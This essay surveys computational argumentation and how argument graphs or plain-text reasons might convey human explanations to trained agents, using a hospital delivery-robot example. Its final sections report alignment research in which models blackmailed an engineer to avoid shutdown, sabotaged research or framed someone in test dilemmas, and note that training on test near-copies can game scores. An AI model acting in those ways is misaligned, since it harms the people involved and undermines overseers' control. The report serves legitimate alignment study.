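# Computational argumentation as a structure for human explanations in agent training

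## Arguments, attacks and defeat, and how agents learn from people

Computational argumentation is a branch of artificial intelligence that represents reasons as a graph and computes which of them a reasoner can accept together. Each node is an argument, meaning a reason for or against a claim or an action. Each directed link is an attack, meaning that the first argument, if it stands, counts against the second. The field took its present form from *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995), which defined acceptance purely by which arguments attack which. The paper also showed that several existing logics of default reasoning, in which a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion, were special cases of this scheme.

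People who train a robot or a software agent have reasons of this kind. A nurse who stops a robot at a door can usually say why, a doctor may disagree, and both may have a point. Common training methods record only a number or a choice between two options. Some researchers try to record the reasons too, as a graph, and use them to shape what the agent learns. In *Argumentation and Machine Learning*, Rago, Čyras and colleagues (2024) surveyed work that combines the two fields. They found a reasonable number of papers on agents that learn by trial and error, mostly in simple simulations, and criticised the shortage of software implementations and user studies.

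### The ward case

A hospital tells its delivery robot to keep out of a ward. A nurse then adds that emergencies are an exception, and that there is one in the ward now. Ten minutes later a doctor reports that the emergency is over. That makes three arguments:

- A: The robot should stay out of the ward.
- B: There is an emergency in the ward, so the robot may go in.
- C: The emergency is over.

B attacks A, and C attacks B, so the graph is a chain: C → B → A.

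Working out which arguments stand starts with those that nothing attacks. Here only C is unattacked, so C stands. C attacks B, so B falls. B was the only argument attacking A, so A stands too. Another pass through the graph changes nothing, which leaves A and C standing, and the robot stays outside.

The same procedure gives different answers at earlier moments. While the robot has only the hospital's instruction, A is accepted. After the nurse has spoken and before the doctor has, nothing attacks B, so A is rejected and the robot may go in. The ban loses its force when the nurse speaks and regains it when the doctor does, without anyone having to withdraw and reissue it. This effect is known as reinstatement. Dung sums up the principle with the old saying "The one who has the last word laughs best".

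In Dung's definition an argumentation framework is a pair: a set of arguments, and a relation that lists which of them attack which. What an argument contains plays no part. If A, B and C were about tax law the verdict would be the same, and if someone had drawn an attack in the wrong place, the procedure would have no means of noticing. The other definitions build on that pair:

- A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks a member.
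- A set S defends an argument if S attacks every attacker of that argument. Dung then calls the argument acceptable with respect to S.
- A conflict-free set is admissible if it defends all its own members.
- A preferred extension is an admissible set that cannot grow any further and stay admissible.
- The grounded extension is the smallest set S for which F(S) = S, where F(S) means all the arguments that S defends.

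In a finite graph, a program can find the grounded extension by applying F to the empty set and then to each result in turn. For the ward:

F(∅) = {C}
F({C}) = {A, C}
F({A, C}) = {A, C}

The third line repeats the second, so {A, C} is the grounded extension. The admissible sets are ∅, {C} and {A, C}. {A} is not admissible because B attacks A and A does not attack B. The largest admissible set is {A, C}, so it is the only preferred extension, and the grounded and preferred semantics agree here.

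The grounded and preferred extensions always agree on a finite graph without loops. Bench-Capon proves in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* that a finite graph with no self-attacking arguments can have several preferred extensions only if it contains a loop of even length. Without loops, the time to compute the answer grows in proportion to the number of attacks. In graphs that have loops, deciding whether an argument belongs to some preferred extension is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The grounded extension can still be computed quickly on any finite graph.

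### Ties, and rankings that break them

When two people directly disagree, their arguments attack each other and form a loop. In *Argumentation Accelerated Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, Gao and Toni give the example of two suggestions for the evening, having dinner at home and having dinner in a restaurant. The suggestions attack each other because each rules out the other.

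Every argument here has an attacker, so F(∅) and the grounded extension are both empty, and a cautious reasoner who follows grounded semantics accepts nothing. Preferred semantics gives two extensions, {home} and {restaurant}, because each suggestion defends itself by attacking its only attacker. A bolder reasoner who follows preferred semantics finds both positions coherent but has no reason to pick either.

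The choice of semantics can matter even when either answer to a disputed question supports the same action. Suppose the robot may leave a parcel at the nurses' desk unless the desk is empty. One message places the day nurse at the desk, and another places the night nurse there instead. The messages attack each other, and both attack the argument that the desk is empty. There are two preferred extensions, one for each nurse, and "leave the parcel" belongs to both. The grounded extension is still empty, because every argument in the graph has an attacker. A robot designed to act on whatever all preferred extensions share would therefore leave the parcel, while one that relies on the grounded extension would keep holding it. Dung notes that, in general, the arguments common to all preferred extensions need not coincide with the grounded extension.

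Sometimes a further argument breaks the tie. Dung's opening example has two speakers whose countries are at war. Each blames the other's government for blocking negotiations by not recognising the speaker's own. One then adds that the other's government is a terrorist government, which would justify not recognising it. Nothing in the exchange attacks this new argument, so it enters the grounded extension first, and that speaker's original complaint then enters too.

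People often accept the same facts but disagree about what matters more. Bench-Capon designed value-based frameworks for these cases. Each argument promotes a value, and each audience (a person or group) has its own ranking of the values. For a given audience, argument X defeats argument Y if X attacks Y and the audience does not rank Y's value above X's. An attack therefore always succeeds when both arguments promote the same value or when the audience has not ranked their values against each other. Removing the failed attacks leaves an ordinary Dung framework.

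Gao and Toni give dinner at home the value "cheap" and dinner in a restaurant the value "time-saving". For someone who ranks cheapness first, the restaurant's attack on home fails and home's attack on the restaurant succeeds. Home then has no successful attacker, so the grounded and preferred extensions are both {home}. If the ranking is reversed, they are both {restaurant}. Bench-Capon proves that such a ranking always gives exactly one preferred extension, which is nonempty, provided that no loop of attacks consists entirely of arguments with the same value.

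Some conclusions hold under every ranking of values. In a case that Bench-Capon takes from the legal literature, Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin through no fault of his own, enters the house of another diabetic, Carla, and uses some of hers. One argument defends him because his life was at stake. A second, from property, attacks the first because he infringed Carla's rights. A third, also from property, attacks the second because he has infringed nothing if he compensates her. So far this is the same chain of three as in the ward, and Hal may take the insulin but must pay. Now someone adds an argument from life against the duty to compensate, that nobody should die for being poor. If life ranks above property, this argument defeats the duty to pay. The objection from Carla's rights then stands again, but it is too weak to defeat Hal's justification. If property ranks higher, the duty to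 pay stands and defeats the objection. Hal may take the insulin either way, and only the payment depends on the ranking. Bench-Capon calls an argument that every audience accepts objectively acceptable. With two values, checking for this takes two runs of the procedure. In the worst case, the number of runs grows with the number of possible rankings, which is 120 for five values.

Nobody should be able to reject a fact by preferring some value to it, so Bench-Capon treats fact as a value that every audience ranks highest. In the ward, A might promote infection control and B might promote life. A hospital that ranked infection control above life would keep the robot out even during the emergency, because B's attack on A would fail. But C is a fact, so it defeats B under any ranking.

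Preference-based frameworks are closely related to value-based ones, but they rank the arguments directly, and an attack fails if its target ranks strictly higher than the attacker. Bench-Capon points out that a value-based framework becomes preference-based when every argument can have its own value. In both kinds, the ranking comes from outside the framework, and someone has to decide whose ranking to use.

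### What an argument is made of

Ranking whole arguments can go wrong because a dispute usually concerns only part of an argument. Modgil and Prakken (2013), in *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation*, make this objection to preference-based frameworks, which do not record where two arguments clash and so can accept inconsistent conclusions. ASPIC+ builds each argument as a tree, with premises at the bottom and rules that lead up to a conclusion. Some premises are axioms, which cannot be attacked. Strict rules guarantee their conclusions, while defeasible rules only create a presumption. An attacker can undermine a premise that is not an axiom, rebut the conclusion of a defeasible rule, or undercut such a rule by showing that it does not apply in this case. Undermining and rebutting succeed only if the part under attack does not rank strictly higher than the attacker, whereas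 undercutting succeeds regardless of rank. The ranking can come from priorities among the rules.

In the ward example, how B attacks A depends on what the nurse meant by her exception. If she meant that the ban does not apply in emergencies, B undercuts A, and the graph is the one-way chain. If she meant that the emergency is a reason to go in, B's conclusion contradicts A's, and each rebuts the other. Both versions give the same result once the doctor's report has removed B. Before the report, the robot may go in under the chain, while the mutual rebuttal leaves the grounded extension empty until someone ranks the two rules. C undermines B's premise that there is an emergency, but the older report contradicts the newer one just as much, so the attack is one-way only if the newer report outranks the older.

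Two further additions are common in work with robots. Bipolar frameworks have support links as well as attacks, so an alarm signal can count in favour of B without attacking anything. Quantitative frameworks give each argument a base score, usually between 0 and 1, which someone has to choose. This is the argument's strength before its attackers and supporters are counted. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (Civit, Andriella and colleagues, 2025) uses both additions. Attackers pull an argument's final strength towards 0 and supporters pull it towards 1, by a formula the designer chooses. An argument with neither keeps its base score, and an attacker and a supporter of equal strength cancel out. The output is a degree of strength for each argument, whereas Dung's semantics give a yes or no.

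### Norms and their exceptions

The ban on entering the ward is a norm, meaning an explicit obligation, permission or prohibition that may have conditions and exceptions. In deontic logic, which formalizes these notions, O p means "p is obligatory", P p means "p is permitted" and F p means "p is forbidden". Each can be defined in terms of the others. F p means the same as O not-p, and P p holds exactly when O not-p does not.

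A permission to enter is the denial of a ban on entering. If a hospital forbids entry but permits it in emergencies, its rules contradict each other during an emergency unless one norm can override another. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) handles this with conditional norms. The ban is F(enter) and the exception is P(enter | emergency). If the agent can infer from what it knows that there is an emergency, the permission defeats the prohibition. When the emergency ends, the ban applies again.

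The literature contains two readings of a robot's decision to enter during the emergency. On the first, staying out remains the ideal and entering is a violation, though perhaps the best choice available. On the second, which Alcaraz adopts, a defeated norm is no longer in force, so the robot breaks no rule. The choice of reading matters for training because a designer who penalises each violation would, on the first reading, penalise the robot for helping.

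Obligations, permissions and prohibitions are all regulative norms, which govern how agents should behave. Constitutive norms define what counts as what. In Alcaraz's example, taking an item from a shop and leaving without paying counts as stealing, unless the person is the shop's manager. The robot also needs constitutive norms to interpret what its sensors register, such as a rule that a flashing light over this door counts as an emergency.

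The field of normative multi-agent systems studies agents under norms. *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2006) defines such a system as one in which agents can decide whether to follow explicitly represented norms, and the system specifies how far agents may change them. Norms are therefore soft constraints. Real systems need to handle violations, but a designer who makes them impossible has no reason to specify what should happen after one. Permissions also fit poorly with the idea of a constraint, since a permission by itself rules nothing out.

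The field developed around agents whose inner workings the researcher had designed. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, argue that its usual definition of how a norm emerges therefore cannot apply to language models. That definition requires a set share of the population (35 to 100 per cent, depending on the paper) to adopt a behaviour through a mechanism the experimenter specified in advance, and nobody specified the mechanisms inside a language model. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) points out that people have also had to translate norms by hand from ordinary language into logic, and proposes using language models to avoid this. In societies of language-model agents, norms rarely take the form of logic, according to *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025). The older field still offers precision about exceptions and violations, but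 it requires people to formalise the norms by hand.

### How an agent learns from people

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent is in a state, which for the robot might combine its position, the parcel it carries and whether the light over the ward door is flashing. It takes an action, such as moving or waiting, receives a reward, which is just a number, and arrives in a new state. A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

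R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

where Rₜ is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In Q-learning, the method that Alcaraz describes, the agent keeps an estimate of this total for every pair of state and action and corrects the estimate after every step. Once the estimates settle, the policy is to take the action with the highest one.

In this basic set-up, people can convey what they want to the robot only through the reward, so a prohibition becomes a penalty that other gains can outweigh. Suppose the hospital awards 10 points for a delivery, deducts 1 point per minute and deducts 5 for entering the ward. If the route through the ward saves eight minutes, then (leaving discounting aside) the best policy goes through the ward every time and scores 3 points more than avoiding it, even though the hospital wanted to ban this. Alcaraz criticises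 AJAR, an earlier framework by Alcaraz and co-workers, for the same problem. AJAR adds a judgement of the agent's conduct to the task reward, so the agent can trade one against the other. That may suit ethical compromises, but an agent is not supposed to trade away compliance with a norm.

Reward shaping adds extra reward during training to steer the agent towards advised actions. Careless bonuses backfire. A robot that earns a point for each step towards the pharmacy, and loses nothing for stepping back, can collect points by pacing up and down. Potential-based shaping, which Gao and Toni use and credit to Ng and colleagues, avoids the problem. In its basic form the designer gives every state s a potential Φ(s), and a move from s to s′ earns the bonus

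γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

With γ = 1, the bonuses over any round trip add up to zero, so an agent gains nothing by pacing back and forth. The advice can speed up learning without changing which policy is best. Poor potentials can also slow learning down, and Gao and Toni observe that the experts whose knowledge the potentials are based on make mistakes and contradict themselves.

People often find it easier to compare two pieces of behaviour than to put a number on either, and preference learning takes advantage of this. A person watches two clips, σ₁ and σ₂, and picks the better one. A reward model, a learned function that predicts how good people would judge a piece of behaviour to be, assigns each clip a total R(σ). The usual link between those totals and the person's choice is the Bradley–Terry model, from the statistics of paired comparisons:

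P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = exp R(σ₁) / (exp R(σ₁) + exp R(σ₂))

The left side is the probability that the person prefers the first clip. It depends only on the difference between the two clips' totals, so totals of 2 and 1 give about 73 per cent and equal totals give 50. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Ordinary reinforcement learning then uses the model's output as its reward.

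Suppose ten members of staff compare a clip of the robot entering the ward with a clip of it waiting outside, and seven prefer the waiting. The best fit scores waiting higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The same ten labels could come from two different disagreements. The seven may care more about infection and the three more about speed, or all ten may agree on the rule but three had not heard that the emergency was over. Passing on the doctor's report would resolve only the second disagreement.

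### Three jobs for a structure of reasons

An argument graph takes more effort to build than a penalty or a label, so it needs to offer something they don't. Researchers want it, in part, to let the agent use justifications. "Stay out, the patients here are infectious" also applies to the next infectious ward, but not to the corridor. An agent that receives only a penalty at one door has to learn where the rule applies through further mistakes. A plain sentence carries the same information as the graph, so the graph also needs some advantage over text.

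That advantage might lie in settling conflicting feedback, the job that Dung's semantics most obviously fit. Civit and colleagues argue that learned models handle conflict only implicitly, through a statistical mapping, whereas a graph sets out the arguments on each side. They add that people can insert or change an argument and get a new decision at once, without retraining. This is true of a robot that consults the graph for every decision. But if the graph only supplied rewards during training, the old verdicts are already built into the policy, and a new argument will not remove them.

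The last use of the graph is to explain constrained behaviour. Suppose the robot is waiting outside the ward with a parcel, and a visitor asks why it does not go in. The robot can answer from the graph that entry is banned except in emergencies, and that the emergency is over. This explanation is faithful, meaning that it reports what determined the action, if the reasoning over A, B and C ruled out the move. But a policy trained on rewards alone might have learned to avoid that door because it opens slowly, in which case the same answer would be just as plausible but false.

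## The case for formal arguments

Two neighbouring research communities argue that people's reasons should take the form of a graph. Researchers in computational argumentation mostly want people to be able to challenge automated decisions, while those in normative multi-agent systems want agents to have explicit rules, and reasons for departing from them. Most of their position papers concern systems that advise people or act for them, so each claim holds for a trained agent such as the delivery robot only under some extra condition.

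Dignum and Dignum (2025), in *Agentifying Agentic AI*, compare traditional software agents with agents built on language models. Traditional agents are controllable but limited, because people have to add all their knowledge by hand. Language-model agents always produce some decision, but occasionally a harmful one that nobody expected. A table in the paper lists argumentation as absent from these newer systems and norms as not modelled. Dignum and Dignum suggest starting from a traditional agent and using language models for specific parts. Sileno and Zurek (2026), in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, complain that AI alignment research has adopted remarkably little from decades of work on normative systems.

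*Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) has the boldest title among the papers that favor argumentation. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) goes further and proposes agents that reason jointly with people through a shared graph. Francesca Toni of Imperial College London co-authored both papers and several others that make the same case, so their agreement is less independent than it looks.

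### Changing a conclusion without retraining

Vasileiou and colleagues imagine a system that advises a physician to prescribe medication X because the symptoms match condition Y and X treats Y effectively. The physician adds that this patient has a contraindication, which attacks the argument about effective treatment. A solver, meaning a program that applies the semantics, then recomputes the whole graph, and the system may instead advise avoiding X. A language model generates the arguments, each linked to its source text, but only the solver determines which are accepted.

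A robot has to act, so the verdict also needs a route into its behaviour. Sileno and Zurek sketch one, in which norms are constraints and values are matters of degree. The norms fix AR(s), the set of acceptable actions in state s, and the agent picks the most valuable action in that set:

a*(s) = argmax v(s, a), over the actions a in AR(s)

The robot stays out of the ward because entering is not in its set of allowed actions, no matter how many points it would gain by entering and incurring the penalty. An argument graph could supply this set, adding entering after the nurse's report and removing it after the doctor's.

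This works only if the robot recomputes the set as it acts and the doctor's report reaches the graph, which rules out a policy that only learned from a graph's rewards. A compromise would be to train a policy that receives the graph's current verdict as part of its state. The policy could then react to a new argument, but only as reliably as it had learned to react to verdicts.

Hard constraints also create problems. Suppose the robot is stuck in the corridor with a blood sample. One norm forbids taking samples into the ward, and another forbids keeping them in the corridor. If neither norm takes priority, AR(s) is empty. Sileno and Zurek call this an unresolved normative conflict, and say that resolving one generally requires asking a person. The designer also has to choose a default for situations that no norm covers. If everything not forbidden is acceptable, the robot may take any action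 in such a situation, but if only explicitly permitted or obligatory actions are acceptable, it may take none.

Dignum and Dignum object to treating norms simply as constraints. In their view, a norm's importance shows when people decide to violate it, as when someone speeds to get a partner in labour to hospital. They add that such violations are too rare and varied for language models to learn easily from data. That is a fair point against relying on data alone, but rare and varied exceptions are also hard for people to write down in advance.

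### Keeping disagreement visible

*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) argues that different kinds of disagreement need different responses. Uncertainty about a fact calls for inquiry, competing proposals call for deliberation, and conflicting interests may call for negotiation. When people legitimately rank values differently, a single recommendation "can conceal whose priorities prevailed".

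The hospital's staff may have split seven to three because the three had not heard a doctor's report, or because the two groups had different priorities. An argument graph would show the first as a missing argument and the second as a different ranking of values. Exchanging arguments can also bring out facts. In Dignum and Dignum's example, experts debating surgery for an elderly patient may discover that one of them knows of a less invasive technique.

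Formal arguments can help in training only if someone collects the reasons before reducing them to a label or a reward. The robot must still either enter or stay out, so someone's ranking has to prevail, but the argument graph records whose ranking it was.

Quantitative frameworks can hide the conflict again. A common formula, DF-QuAD, appears in Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026), in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*. For an argument with base score b, one attacker of strength x and one supporter of strength y, the final strength is

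b − b(x − y) if x > y, and b + (1 − b)(y − x) otherwise.

If "enter the ward" has a base score of 0.5, a supporter with a score of 0.8 and an attacker with a score of 0.6, its final strength is 0.6. If the attacker also scores 0.8, the final strength is 0.5, the same as if there were no supporter or attacker. Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) call this property balance and count it as desirable in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*. It is a reasonable way to score an argument, but people need to see the argument graph as well as the score to tell whether strong arguments cancelled out or nobody made any.

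### Deciding and explaining with the same graph

Vasileiou and colleagues want people to inspect and edit the reasoning itself, whereas many explanation methods try to reconstruct afterwards why an opaque model produced its output. If a solver derives a decision from a graph, the graph faithfully explains that decision, so Dejl and colleagues call such explanations "faithful by construction". They contrast these with language models' written reasoning, which can leave out factors that affected the answer.

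The claim depends on the graph determining the agent's decisions. Rago and colleagues describe one system where it does not and one where it does, both in simulated robot soccer. The first builds a graph from logs of what trained agents did, so the graph only approximates their policies. The second uses reinforcement learning to rank the arguments in an expert's graph and then selects actions using that graph, so the explanation must match the behaviour.

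Even when a graph is used to make decisions, it explains only those decisions. If the robot follows Sileno and Zurek's formula, the graph explains why it stayed out of the ward. But the robot's choice to wait by the door instead of taking the long way round depends on v, which may be a neural network that nobody can read. If a language model writes the graph, the graph also cannot show why the model chose those arguments and left out others.

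### Contesting a decision

A system is contestable if people can challenge its decisions and get mistakes corrected. In Europe, Article 22(3) of the General Data Protection Regulation includes a right to contest certain automated decisions. The OECD's AI principles also call for information that lets people challenge outcomes that harm them. Leofante and colleagues stress that contestability requires more than explainability, which usually carries no duty to fix anything. They say it requires an explanation, grounds for the challenge, a way for the two sides to interact, and redress.

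Their example is a bank whose rules refuse loans to people without continuous employment, defined as having a job and no career breaks. An applicant is rejected because she took breaks for parental leave. An explanation that only names career breaks as the decisive factor gives her little basis for challenging the decision. If she can see the rules, she can object that the definition is biased against parents. The bank can then add an exception for parental leave, which would also help other applicants.

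Dejl and colleagues distinguish local contestability, where a correction fixes one case, from global contestability, where it changes the shared reasoning and improves later decisions too. Their system, ArgEval, uses a language model to turn clinical guidelines on glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, into one general graph per treatment. For each patient, it removes the arguments whose conditions don't apply. In their case study, contesting the result for a single case substantially improved the system's performance.

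An error in a shared graph affects every later case that uses it. Dejl and colleagues tested their system on 360 patient descriptions and nine treatments, using labels from rules that an oncologist had reviewed and helped to write. The best version matched about 88 per cent of the labels, roughly the same as the language models did when answering directly, and used far less computation. The worst matched only 44 per cent. The researchers attributed the wide variation to flaws in the general graphs.

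Some researchers approach contestation by starting from the outcome a person wants. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a film that scores 0.827 when a user thinks it should score 0.3. Their algorithm searches for changes to the weights of the links that would produce the desired score. *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (2026) studies the same kind of problem for the arguments' initial strengths. This is harmless for films, since users are the authority on their own taste. But in a hospital, knowing which numbers would get the robot through the door doesn't give anyone a reason to change them. These methods offer redress without the grounds that Leofante and colleagues also require.

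Redress is the hard part for a trained agent. Leofante and colleagues concede that redress may sometimes involve fine-tuning or retraining a model that has learned from data. A successful challenge to the robot's reasons would then start another round of training, and someone would have to check that the policy had changed only as intended.

### What can be proved

The graph and the semantics together determine the answer. Two hospitals that use the same graph under grounded semantics must accept the same arguments, and anyone can check the computation. There is no comparable guarantee when a language model produces a verdict from a page of reasons, because rewording the page may change the verdict.

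Quantitative frameworks have guarantees too. Yin and colleagues (2025) prove for several common semantics that, in a graph without loops, increasing the weight of a direct attack never strengthens the argument it attacks, and increasing the weight of a direct support never weakens the argument it supports. They also prove that the strengths a person can give an argument by adjusting the weights form an unbroken range, and show how to compute its two ends. If the top of the range is 0.7, reaching 0.8 requires changing the arguments or their base scores.

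These guarantees have limits. In graphs with loops, the computation sometimes fails to settle, which leaves the strengths undefined. When a link affects the conclusion along several paths, some helpful and some harmful, giving it more weight can strengthen or weaken the conclusion. According to Yin and colleagues (2026), nobody yet knows whether existing semantics keep rankings stable under small changes in the evidence. Under the DF-QuAD formula, a small change can reverse a decision. Suppose the robot enters whenever the strength of "enter the ward" exceeds 0.5, and the supporter has a strength of 0.8. If the attacker's strength is 0.79, the result is 0.505 and the robot goes in. If it is 0.81, the result is 0.495 and the robot stays out, although few people could defend choosing one value over the other.

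### What the proofs leave open

All of these results assume that the graph is given. Whether people supply good graphs and whether a trained policy follows them are empirical questions. Mirsky and colleagues note that the formal layer's guarantees depend on the extracted arguments being accurate and complete. Sileno and Zurek warn that formalised norms may be incomplete, misinterpreted or out of date.

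The two uncertainties compound. If the graph captures what people meant in 90 per cent of cases, and the policy independently follows the graph in 90 per cent, then both happen in only 81 per cent of cases, even though the solver in between makes no errors.

Advocates of formal arguments admit that the evidence is thin. Leofante and colleagues argue mainly that argumentation is well suited to contestable AI, which is a weaker claim than the one in their title. They accept that other formal techniques could support parts of it, and leave the evidence for their claim to future work. Vasileiou and colleagues ask whether correcting arguments saves time compared with working alone, whether joint decisions contain fewer errors, whether people can find mistakes and have their corrections carry through, and whether the process reduces mental effort. Rago and colleagues note that where argumentation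 has improved machine learning, the benefits typically relied on experts supplying rules or preferences. They are also unsure whether modern machine learning still has the problems that these systems addressed.

### Where the formal and plain-text views part

Supporters of plain text can accept every theorem and still doubt that the graph is worth having. The dispute comes down to five points.

- Cost of encoding. The nurse can say "emergencies are an exception" in two seconds. Turning that into a graph means deciding which argument it attacks and how, and perhaps choosing a base score. The formal view needs this work to pay for itself through reuse, or needs a language model to do it cheaply.
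- Gain in learning. It is unclear whether a graph teaches an agent anything more than the sentence it came from, once the agent can read the sentence.
- Handling of conflict. A semantics applies the same rule every time, and anyone can see which priority decided the case. A language model reading the same reasons may be less consistent, but it can take account of a consideration that nobody thought to encode.
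- Match with human judgement. People may not accept and reject arguments in the way that grounded semantics or DF-QuAD does. Models that learn from human text have a different problem, which is that they may follow whatever view appears most often. Dignum and Dignum give vaccination and climate change as examples.
- Quality of explanation. A graph that made the decision is faithful, but a visitor outside the ward may get nothing from a diagram of forty arguments. A fluent sentence is easier to follow and may be false.

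## The case for plain text

The nurse told the robot about the emergency exception in one sentence, and the doctor ended the exception in another. People who favour plain text would leave both explanations as sentences. Hospital staff already write their reasons in policies, emails and handover notes, and language models can read all of these without anyone turning them into a graph first.

Plain text can also express things that are awkward to encode in a graph. Suppose the nurse writes, "Keep it out unless it's really urgent. I'm mostly worried about the transplant patients in bay 1." The nurse has given a rule, roughly how strong an exception has to be, and the reason for the rule. To turn this into a graph, a designer has to decide how urgent "really urgent" is and whether bay 1 needs its own argument. Any base score the designer assigns would also be more precise than what the nurse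 had in mind.

The purpose matters most when something unexpected happens. If the transplant patients move to another floor, the nurse's reason implies that the robot should now keep out of a different room, although she never wrote that rule. A graph can include the purpose as an argument, but somebody still has to link it to the new room. A language model can make that link when the case comes up. OpenAI justifies its own approach similarly in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which says that models need to understand people's intentions and values because instructions don't explicitly address every situation.

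Supporters of text can add that some formal systems already rely on a language model to write the graph. A model that can interpret the nurse's explanation well enough to place her attack correctly may also be able to act on the explanation directly. Supporters of formal systems can reply that a model may interpret a reason correctly once and still apply it inconsistently.

### How text enters training

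If a language model controls the robot, the doctor's message can go into its prompt without any training. This helps only if the model already gives such messages the right weight. Researchers have tried several ways of using text to teach models to do so.

One way is to have a model criticise its own work. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a method for this called Constitutional AI in December 2022. A model drafts an answer, criticises the draft in light of a written principle, and revises it. The revised answers then serve as training examples. GenAI Systems Lab's *Constitutional AI* contrasts this with training on human preference labels, where the standards exist only in the labellers' heads and nobody can audit them. Advocates of argument graphs make the same complaint about labels. But the revised answer need not mention the principle behind it, and when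 it doesn't, the model has to infer the reason from the result.

Another way is to train the model to reason from the principles. In *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), Guan and colleagues at OpenAI showed a model the relevant safety policy and had it write out its reasoning about a request before answering. They then removed the policy from the prompt and trained the model on the reasoning and the answer, so that it learned to recall the policy for itself. Finally, they used reinforcement learning in which a second model scored the answers with the policy in view.

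A model can also learn from documents that describe how an AI behaves and why. For the hospital, these might be a memo about infection control, a report on an outbreak, and a short story about a porter who waits outside a ward. None has to show a robot choosing what to do at a door. Ideally, the model absorbs the reasons as it absorbs other facts about the world, and acts on them later.

Learning from explanations is an older idea than today's language-model agents. In *Tell Me Why!* (2022), Lampinen and colleagues trained agents in a simulated world to pick the odd one out from a group of objects. After each choice, the agent received a short explanation, which it was also trained to predict. Predicting the text pushed the agent's neural network to represent the properties that mattered, and this helped agents learn tasks that they struggled to learn from reward alone. In some versions,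 the right object differed from the others in several ways, and the agent needed the explanation to tell which difference counted. The explanations influenced which property the agents relied on when the researchers later tested the properties separately. A penalty at the ward door is ambiguous in the same way, since the robot could have incurred it for entering the ward, for carrying a parcel, or for moving too fast.

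All of these methods train the reasons into the policy, so a later message from the doctor won't remove them, just as it wouldn't undo the effect of rewards from a graph.

### Teaching Claude Why

Anthropic has run the most direct test of whether a model learns more from reasons than from examples of correct behaviour. Its researchers reported in 2025 that models from several companies sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used these dilemmas to compare ways of training models out of such misconduct. They mainly measured the average rate of misconduct across three scenarios, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research, or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 started at 22 per cent.

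The researchers first generated scenarios much like the test and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which it had an incentive to misbehave but did not. Misconduct fell only to 15 per cent. Choosing transcripts by a reward model's score worked even worse. The researchers thought this was because the reward model was poor at recognising good conduct in such settings.

They then changed the content of the examples by giving the model an extra instruction while generating the transcripts, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to object openly to unjust rules without breaking them. They deleted the instruction before training. The model resisted temptation in these transcripts too, but it was more likely to discuss its values and explain its choice. Training on the best set reduced misconduct to about 3 per cent, and nearly tripling the data reduced it to about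 1 per cent.

The most efficient dataset resembled the test less. In it, a user faces the dilemma and asks for advice, and the model gives a considered answer in line with *Claude's Constitution*. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) is Anthropic's statement of how it wants Claude to behave, and says that it plays a crucial role in training. The advice dataset matched the earlier result with 3 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one) instead of 85 million, and the resulting model also did better on a broader automated audit. The broader audit matters because training on near-copies of a test can improve the score without fixing the fault. Anthropic did train Claude Sonnet 4.5 on near-copies, and its blackmail rate fell to near zero, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

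Producing the advice dataset took six steps, and the last mattered most. In that step, which again used critique and revision, Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it better. Without the rewriting, misconduct was 19 per cent, close to its starting level. This result suggests that the benefit depends heavily on the quality of the written answer.

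Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well, in which a narrator describes the character's reasons. A large, well-constructed set of these texts reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. In experiments on a smaller model, the benefits of training on constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

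This is good evidence that text containing reasons can teach a model something that examples of correct behaviour do not. But the experiments don't isolate the effect of the reasons, because an instruction to reflect, or a rewrite guided by the constitution, can change an answer's tone, caution and substance along with its explanation. One of the extra instructions contained no ethical reasons. It told the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals, and placing this instruction before well-behaved answers during training reduced misconduct further. The researchers' explanation is that the instruction makes bad behaviour more likely, so the model learns more from good answers given in spite of it.

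The study also doesn't test argument graphs' intended use, which is reconciling different people's views. One company wrote the constitution, so the model never had to reconcile a nurse's views with a doctor's or one hospital's norms with another's. Some of the model's reasoning would still fit in a graph. In a sample answer after training, it considers complaining that a plan to replace it is rushed, then rejects the complaint because the chief executive has already approved the plan. A graph would represent this as an argument and an attack on it, but the model expressed both in ordinary prose.

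### How far the lesson carries

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), a colleague at Anthropic, was more pessimistic. He writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is directly relevant to training with documents and stories, which also aims to shape character.

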